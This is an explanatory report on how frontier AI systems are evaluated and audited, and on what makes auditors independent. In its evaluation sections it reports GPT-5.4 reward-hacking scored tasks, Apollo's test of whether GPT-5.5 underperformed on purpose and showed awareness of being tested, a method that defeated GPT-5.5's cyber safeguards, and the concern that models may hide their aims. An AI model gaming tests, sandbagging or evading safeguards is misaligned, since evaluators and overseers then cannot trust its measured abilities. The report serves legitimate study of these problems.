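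The next step is to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A multiple-choice quiz about hacking terms mostly measures knowledge, so a model could do well on it without being able to break into anything. The network asks evaluators to justify their choice of tasks, compare the test with similar ones and discuss its limits. For *Measuring What Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in the choice of tasks, the scoring and the definition of what was being measured. Auditors therefore need to check published benchmarks before relying on them.

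The network suggests reading individual questions, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and asking whether the model could have seen them in training. It also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to measure whatever software can easily mark. Evaluators should compare a sample of the software's marks with human judgements.

Evaluators must then draw out the model's ability, a process known as elicitation. A model may fail because the instructions were unclear or because it had too little time to reason. Evaluators adjust such things and test again, but if they keep adjusting until the score rises, they may only be fitting the instructions to those particular questions. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five questions, refines the setup on 70 to 80 percent of the questions, and calculates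 the final score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which must stay unseen until then.

This split makes the score more trustworthy but less precise. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the final score might depend on only 50. If a model answers half of those correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 64 percent. A rival model that scored 60 percent might be no better. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each set matters more than the set's share of the total.

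Evaluators should run a small trial to catch faults before the full test, and keep complete records of the questions, answers and settings. They should also read some of the transcripts, because an average score does not show whether a model misunderstood the instructions, refused to answer or found the solutions in a file left in the test environment. The company hosting the model can also affect results, because different hosts may run versions of the same model with noticeably different abilities.

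The last step is reporting. NIST's draft addresses analysis and reporting, while the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. In a separate publication, NIST used results from 22 frontier models to demonstrate statistical techniques that often measure this uncertainty more precisely. The Canadian institute in the network argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold material such as questions about chemical weapons.

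Even a carefully measured average success rate does not show a customer whether an AI system's failures are predictable. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, each succeed 70 percent of the time. If one always fails at the same kinds of task, its owner can give those to a person, but if the other fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything it does. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST to have evaluators run each task several times and report how consistent the results are. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that, among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

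Their complaint matters especially for safety audits because averages count all failures equally, even though deleting a customer database may do far more harm than producing a report in the wrong format. The researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

### How the harness changes a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on its test harness, which is the prompts, tools, software and computing budget an evaluator uses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to attack simulated computer networks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.

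An auditor who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could do. Even the result at 100 million tokens is a lower limit on its ability, because nobody knows when the model would have stopped improving. Reporting that result as the model's maximum would be a mistake, particularly if a criminal gang could afford more tokens.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects test results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work to keep the important details available. If the harness lacks this feature, an evaluator might conclude that the model lacks an ability when it has only lost access to details from earlier in the task.

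Scoring rules can affect results just as much. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the task. Once METR excluded these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A model's score also depends on how its attempts are counted. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and an evaluator gives it five independent attempts per task. Its average score is 30 percent, but it has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving a task at least once and only about a 16 percent chance of solving it at least three times. The 83 percent figure is the most relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 16 percent figure to a hospital that needs dependable results.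 Publishing any of these numbers without explaining the scoring rule would mislead some readers.

For this reason, OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average. Many criminals can afford $500, so a 2 percent success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

Using one harness for every model can make a comparison consistent but still underestimate what one of the models can do, because a harness that suits one company's model may handicap another's. The network's approach is to mark all models' answers in the same way, but to match prompts and other settings only as closely as the purpose of the test requires. An evaluator comparing prompts should use the same ones for every model, while an evaluator looking for the most a model can do may need different prompts for different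 models.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. To compare systems, it wants evaluators to fix the tasks, scoring and budget and use a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To estimate how capable one system is, it wants them to use the strongest credible harness. METR's time-horizon tests take the shared approach. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new setup, since the old and new scores might not have been comparable.

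### What evaluators should disclose

OpenAI wants a report to begin with the claim that the test was designed to support. This may concern what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. The report should then disclose:

- what kinds of task the test contained;
- which model, tools, harness and safeguards the evaluator tested;
- how many attempts, and how much time, money and computing the evaluator allowed;
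- how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance, or the strongest attack;
- how the evaluator checked whether the score was misleading, and what happened to any suspect results.

The final item covers faults that can raise or lower a score. Reward hacking and previous exposure to the answers make a model look more capable than it is, while refusals, impossible tasks and deliberate underperformance make it look less capable. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened.

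Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why the extra detail is useful. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might stop its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. In 52 percent of these cases, and in none of the control cases, the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its aims. The correct answers are reassuring, but the model may have given them because it suspected a test.

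Audits that test safeguards need to describe the attacker in similar detail. The UK institute's experts found one attack method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. They built a harness to keep applying the method throughout a long task. An evaluator who tried only simple prompts would have missed this method.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks evaluators of its models' abilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding tool, and warns that an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate a danger. Both points are defensible, since many customers use Codex and few criminals could afford such a budget. But a developer that helps write the rules may find it easier to argue against an unwelcome result. Independent evaluators therefore need to make the final choice of harness and budget, even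 if they accept the developer's advice on getting the best from its model.

### How AILuminate turns results into grades

Even when a test is well run, somebody has to decide whether the score is good enough. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for general-purpose chatbots. It covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons capable of mass killing. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, but the official test uses another 12,000 that stay private. A group of AI models then identifies the answers that violate the benchmark's rules.

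The grade depends mainly on how many violating answers a system gives compared with a reference system. MLCommons builds this reference from the two best-performing models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the MLCommons grading scale, only the top grade has an absolute threshold. The right-hand column below applies the rules to a hypothetical test of 12,000 prompts in which the reference system gives 240 violating answers, or 2 percent.

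| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many, up to 3 times | 361–720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 120–360 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 12–119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

A chatbot could therefore give 360 violating answers and be rated "Good", which MLCommons uses to mean competitive with the present state of the art. A buyer could misread the grade as "safe enough for my patients". An unchanged chatbot can also receive a different grade if the reference system changes. In the example, a system with 96 violating answers is "Very Good", but it would drop to "Good" if MLCommons adopted a better reference system that gave only 120 violating answers.

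The test prompts are deliberately hazardous, so the violation rates are a poor guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use. A system with a violation rate of 1 percent in the test might go wrong in far fewer than one in a hundred everyday conversations, because most people never ask such questions.

AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that the first version, released in December 2024, was also limited to English text and to single questions and answers. It could not detect a chatbot that gave sensible advice at first but dangerous advice after an hour of conversation. It also did not test agents that send emails or change files.

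In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested became less safe when evaluators used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. A good grade in normal use is useful evidence of how a chatbot answers plainly worded hazardous requests, but a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers would also want to see the results under attack.

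### Reviews against a developer's own safety framework

A developer can also set its own criteria in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

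Homewood and colleagues distinguish these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. A company that promised only to think about safety, as in the example from Brundage and colleagues, would pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. A company that promised six expert tests and completed five would fail the compliance review, even though it had probably done more to prevent a disaster than the first company.

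The main objection to compliance reviews is that vague commitments may set a low bar and turn the review into box-ticking. Vague commitments also limit how far readers can compare companies. Homewood and colleagues accept the objection and cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, in which the company described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "may" seek outside advice before certain decisions, so it would have complied whether or not it asked anyone.

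Companies can replace a vague promise with a condition and a required action, such as "if a model passes this test, we will consult two outside experts before release". Reviewers can also list commitments that are too vague to check. Both would make later reviews more demanding, but a company could still choose undemanding conditions to pass easily.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the review. The simplest is to mark each promise as kept, partly kept or broken. This takes few resources and is easy to follow, but reviewers may interpret the same promise differently.

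A more rigorous method is to turn each promise into controls, which are specific measures a reviewer can check. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the main threats every three months and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection. This leaves less room for interpretation, but staff could hold every meeting without anyone noticing that the safety case was wrong.

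The remaining method is to rate how mature the company's processes are, usually on a scale from one to five. For example, suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will gain dangerous abilities. At level one, it makes few or no forecasts. At level three, it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At level five, the forecasts are extremely accurate and the reviewer can reproduce the accuracy scores. Companies often aim for level three because reaching level five in every process would be expensive. This method encourages steady improvement, but a company may put more effort into refining its procedures than into fixing an urgent problem.

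Compliance reviews are most useful when readers can see the framework, the method and the reasons for the verdict. Without these, readers who see a pass know only that the company kept its promises, and cannot tell how demanding those promises were. Reviewers can still catch a company that publishes an impressive policy and then ignores it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control its work with AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards used around the world, published the standard in December 2023. It applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

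To meet the standard, an organisation must decide which activities its management system covers, give people responsibility for them, assess the risks and decide how to deal with them. It must also consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, check whether its measures work, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. The organisation explains which controls it uses and why it left out any others.

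Under the standard, an organisation chooses its own risk criteria, within limits set by the law and its other obligations. The standard does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers or list abilities that a model must not have. A hospital and a frontier AI developer can therefore both use it, but their certificates don't show that their systems are equally safe.

Certification companies separate from ISO issue the certificates. They examine an organisation's documents, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had an organised system for managing AI risks, but it doesn't show whether a particular Claude model could hide bad aims from its developer's tests, which METR asked about.

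Buyers also need some assurance that the certification company is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to an older standard for companies that certify management systems of any kind. These include what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 when deciding whether to recognise a certification company as competent and impartial.

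The buyer therefore has only indirect assurance about the AI system. An accreditation body checks the certification company, which checks the developer's management, which is supposed to control the system. ISO/IEC 42006 may make certificates more consistent, but they would still cover only the developer's management and wouldn't show that anyone had tested the model.

Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise their information security certificates but share the audit reports only with people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. If companies treat ISO/IEC 42001 the same way, a cautious buyer will at least need to ask which products the certificate covers and request the full report.

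### Whether it is too early to standardise

Supporters of common standards don't want every auditor to invent its own method, because nobody could then compare the results. The UK institute expects agreement among leading testing bodies to make evaluations easier to compare. Common standards also help companies that combine a model from one supplier with software from another. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that common assessment criteria would let organisations reuse each other's evidence instead of starting again. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation to turn broad international standards into criteria that assessors can apply.

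Standardising early is risky, according to its critics, because evaluation methods are still changing quickly. Many evaluators used to test a model as a chatbot, asking it a question and marking the answer. A detailed standard based on that practice would have missed how much an agent's tools, budget and software affect the result. Companies would have spent money passing an outdated test, and those that had built their procedures around it would have had a reason to resist changing it.

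The gaps in the network's guidance support this objection. The guidance covers automatically marked tests, which evaluators can repeat with little effort. It leaves out red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than without it. The omitted methods are among the most informative for judging severe risks. If regulators or customers treated the existing guidance as a complete safety test, developers could concentrate on the tests that are easiest to standardise.

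Work on the missing parts has begun. The network plans guidance on agents, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) But drafting takes time. NIST's consultation on AI 800-2 closed in March, but the network's July guidance still referred to the January draft.

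One reply to the critics is to standardise the process and leave the choice of test open. NIST took this approach in August with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would build their own assessments in four stages. They would set their objectives, design suitable measurements, apply them, and question what the combined evidence means. NIST has also planned a more general testing standard that does not focus on specific methods.

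This approach avoids making a poor test a permanent part of the rules, and it suits organisations with different risks, such as hospitals and banks. It can also discourage box-ticking, since an organisation has to explain why its evidence answers its question. As Corporate Compliance Insights says, the aim should not be to show that a system has "passed TEVV". But the approach gives up much of the comparability the standard was meant to provide. Two developers could follow all four stages but choose different tests, and nobody could rank their published results.

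A second reply is to standardise disclosure first. Whatever their method, auditors can report the exact model, the harness, the budget and the faults they checked for. Readers can then see whether two results are comparable, though reporting these details doesn't make them so. Disclosure also helps other evaluators repeat a test and discover that a method is weak. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible. Disclosure rules can become a formality too, if evaluators fill in every field and nobody reads the answers, but they are less likely than a fixed test to become obsolete.

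Another way to get comparable results is to have one neutral organisation test everyone. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. NIST can replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for hundreds of auditors to change their practice. But a mistake in its test would affect every result, and there would be no independent method to reveal it.

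Standards can also include arrangements for revising them. Manheim and colleagues, for example, want a standing board to keep revising audit methods as AI develops. As METR's retesting of models after it changed its software shows, each revision requires somebody to label the versions, run old models through the new test and explain any change in the scores. This costs money, and developers may withdraw old models before anyone can retest them.

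The objection to early standards is strongest against fixed pass marks and detailed test methods for severe risks, because auditors do not yet know how to measure some of those risks well and a pass could give false reassurance for years. It is much weaker against rules on recording what an auditor did, because auditors will need those records whichever methods prove best. Comparable grades can reasonably come sooner for common, easily recognised failures, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a violent crime, than for problems that are harder to detect, such as a model that may be hiding its aims.

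## What makes an auditor independent

Common standards make it harder for auditors to hide a lenient judgement, but even auditors from outside the company may have reasons to be lenient. An auditor who wants to keep the company as a client, or to get a job there, can follow an agreed test exactly and still leave out an awkward question or describe a bad result mildly.

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who decides what the audit covers, who controls access to the company's models and staff, who decides what the auditor may publish, and who checks the auditor's work. If the company does any of these things, it can put pressure on the auditor, often without making an explicit demand.

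### Where the pressure comes from

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found evidence of this problem in about 28 million emissions tests in New York, where car owners choose which garage tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. More AI auditors would ease the present shortage, but if developers choose among them, the extra competition could also make audits more lenient.

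Payment can weaken an auditor's independence even when the fee does not depend on the result, because the auditor may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that these limits suit frontier AI, which has few companies. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each. To stay below 15 percent, it would need a seventh equal client or other income, for example from auditing ordinary businesses that use AI.

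A company that decides what an audit covers can pay for an accurate report on only its safest product. It can also reward auditors with access. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors in this position may soften a finding to avoid losing access to the next model. They suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

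An auditor's independence also depends on who controls publication, since a company that can block a report has little to fear from it. If nobody checks the auditor's work, readers cannot tell whether the audit was done carefully.

An auditor can be independent in some ways but not others. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis by the METR staff who now work inside the company, but it chose METR, decides what METR can see and may redact confidential evidence.

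### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2000, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

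Enron's fees came to less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 10 percent limit on revenue from any one client would not have prevented the conflict of interest. The partners who looked after Enron had much more to lose from offending it than the firm as a whole did. A revenue limit for AI auditors would therefore work better if it also applied to the team or office doing the audit. Rules against selling other services to the same client would help too.

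The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the new flight-control software, and had described the result as "catastrophic". Some of the employees who represented the regulator knew about this test but did not report it. They had the access and expertise that outside AI auditors usually lack, but they depended on Boeing for their jobs.

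### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent audits. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, now appears in its place in White House statements. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

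1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risks involving cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with their findings.

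The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. According to the White House's account, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for its controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

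This timetable also creates a conflict. The auditors will arrive about a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, so a company may ask its auditor to help design the controls. The auditor would then have to judge its own advice.

The safety commitments that major AI developers reached with the White House are voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing them. President Trump called them "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described them as a start.

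Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, raises a more basic objection in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists a year of deep access, while the other pays the firm that built its controls for a favourable review of a few of them. Desai would gain from rules that favour accredited firms such as Schellman, but the accord does leave these questions open.

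The accord's new board committees could reduce this conflict of interest. In companies listed on US stock exchanges, an independent committee of the board hires the financial auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. If the AI companies gave their new committees the same powers, the managers responsible for launching models would no longer choose the auditor. Some conflict would remain because the directors would still have a duty to the company's owners.

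### The auditors named so far

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News reports of the December meeting did not name an auditor for any of the six companies.

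Anthropic's criteria are more specific than the accord's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and in how tests of them can go wrong. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational dependence is easy to overlook. For example, if an auditor marks thousands of test answers with software that runs on the audited company's model, the company could halt the audit by closing the auditor's account.

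Accenture is the most debatable choice. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and help other businesses adopt it. Accenture may well have useful experience of how large organisations control their systems, and it could keep its evaluators away from its sales staff. But it would still have a partnership to protect if the evaluators found something alarming. METR and SecureBio have a weaker commercial motive, though they too need Anthropic's cooperation.

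### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court order from the 1990s required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a random half of 473 plants. Over two years, the researchers and the regulator made four changes for these plants:

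- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plants no longer paid.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat about a fifth of the pollution readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the true figure was about 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close together, just below the limit.

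Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. Some firms audited plants under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was the old system, and that hiring more honest auditors would not have solved it.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and much of the reduction came from the worst polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle would have moved to about the 42nd percentile. A plant that could no longer buy a false report had more reason to cut its emissions, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties for extreme pollution. The accord imposes no such penalties on the AI companies that signed it.

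| Question | Old Gujarat system | Reformed Gujarat system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Not specified, but probably the developer |
| What does the audit cover? | Pollutants set by the regulator | The same | The company's safety controls, without detailed tests |
| Who receives the report? | The regulator | The regulator | The board committee |
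| Who checks the auditor? | No routine back-checks | Independent technical staff | Nobody specified |

On the choice of auditor and probably on payment, the accord resembles the system that failed.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy because it requires no new science, and the fee could be high enough for the auditor to do the work properly. Random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can test for some risks, such as an AI system helping someone make biological weapons. Even a random choice between two qualified teams would prevent a company from dropping the stricter one. But Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo audits, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse access if it dislikes the auditor it is assigned.

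Back-checks might work better for some AI tests than for pollution. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. But a developer can save an exact copy of a model, including its filters and settings, so a second team can repeat the test months later. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access. They also want to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

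A back-check is much less useful for judgements. Nobody can measure whether a model would try to hide bad aims, so a second auditor could only offer another opinion. Paying auditors for accuracy could then do harm, because they might earn more by guessing the second auditor's opinion than by reporting a real worry.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that better incentives reduce dishonest reporting, but weak evidence on how much they would improve an AI audit when the tests themselves are poor. The Gujarat auditors could have measured pollution correctly but had reasons not to, whereas an honest AI auditor may still miss a dangerous ability. The experiment also made several changes at once, so a developer that copied only one could not assume it would get the same benefit.

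### AEF-1 and the minimum conditions for evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing in AI to a common set of independence rules. Eight organisations founded the forum in December 2025, including METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI. Until then, each evaluator usually negotiated its own confidential contract, and the public sometimes did not learn the evaluator's name.

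According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, define their measures and decide what counts as success or failure. They must also disclose who they are, what they covered, what access they had and any limits on publication. Readers can then see whether a company withheld a model or set the scope narrowly, even if the evaluator couldn't prevent it. Early adopters included METR, SecureBio and Transluce, one of the founders.

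AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, goes further. It says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should not have other significant business with the company they assess. On a plain reading, this would exclude a firm with a partnership as large as Accenture's. The letter also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

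Other conditions deal with the pressure that comes after a bad finding. Evaluators should be able to talk to the company's board without going through its managers. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their conclusions are unflattering. The company could still redact material to protect interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property, but only for a limited time. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment might be defensible as protecting intellectual property, but with a time limit readers would at least know they could eventually see the evidence.

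In the meantime, a simpler safeguard for readers is to mark where an audit's conclusions draw on non-public evidence. METR tried to mark every such place in its May review of Anthropic's report on automated research.

Many of the signatories work for evaluators, so they would benefit from better access and secure funding. The conditions also have no legal force. An evaluator can refuse to work for a developer that demands a veto over publication, but the developer may find another evaluator that accepts. The conditions would be much stronger if all the leading evaluators insisted on them, or if governments required them.

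### Who should pay

Most AI evaluators are now funded by a mixture of developer payments and donations. Donations avoid some of the conflict of interest, but donors can stop giving, and charities may struggle to fund audits of every frontier company each year. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to direct payment by developers before the industry grows much larger, though they don't recommend a particular one.

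Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put top companies' capital spending in 2025 at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, even $10 million would pay for at least sixteen of the most basic audits, or up to ten of the next level.

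An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, approve methods and rotate assessors after a fixed period, so that no team became too attached to one company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. This arrangement would reproduce much of what worked in Gujarat except the back-checks, which the fund could easily commission too.

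The fund's main weakness is that developers would help set it up. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The developers could then influence the fund's rules, and a company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing. A compulsory levy run by a regulator would be harder to avoid, but it would need a new law and would give the government influence over the auditors.

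Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that covers an AI company loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate report. This incentive is strongest for losses that insurers expect to cover, such as a customer's lawsuit over a faulty AI agent. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would exceed the policy's limit or bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer would not bear most of the cost. Customers in sensitive industries, such as hospitals, could share the cost of an audit, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

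Rotating auditors means losing experience with the company. A new auditor spends weeks learning how the company works and may ask questions that its predecessor had already settled. METR, by contrast, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and can spot changes between them. Keeping some of the specialists when the lead auditor rotates, or overlapping the old and new teams, can preserve this experience.

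### Who checks the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board writes auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits, and can fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

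Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. For years, some countries did not let the board inspect their auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in these countries with auditors who were open to inspection. Those who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

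However, inspections have not made financial audits reliably good. In 2023, more than twenty years after Enron, the board found that 46 percent of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Without the board, investors would not have known that the problem was so common.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. It would set standards, inspect audits, and accredit auditors, and it could withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. They would fill a significant part of its board with people from outside both AI and auditing to prevent the AI industry from capturing it. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that it would be harder for one government to control the body.

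Accreditation would also help buyers. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell from outside which firms can do the work. In the same article, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that people will always suspect bias when a company pays its assessor, so an accreditor should make sure every assessor follows the same rules.

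An oversight body would need experts who understand frontier AI well enough to criticise an audit, and would have to compete with auditors and developers to hire them. It would also need legal powers that may take years to obtain. Brundage and colleagues suggest that donors, insurers and investors pay for independent reviews of published audits in the meantime. Reviewers could check whether a report meets AEF-1 and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. A poor public review might embarrass the companies that hire the auditor, though it wouldn't stop the auditor from working.

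The checks should cover auditors' security as well as their judgement. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an access key for models that were already public. A similar theft would be far more serious at an auditor with access to unreleased models or internal company systems.

### Private firms, government institutes and outside researchers

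A contracted private auditor, whether a company or a nonprofit, can get deep access without waiting for a new law. They can stay for months, interview staff and return after every major release. Large accounting and security firms know how to gather evidence, document it and defend a written opinion, while specialists such as METR know how models fail. Firms and specialists can work together under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report. The main weakness of contracted auditors is that the developer can usually end the relationship.

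Government institutes do not need the developer's money. Some can use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, which private auditors cannot lawfully obtain without clearance. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its US counterpart has far fewer resources. A government can also give its testers legal powers, as it does for tax and food inspectors, though many AI tests still depend on voluntary agreements.

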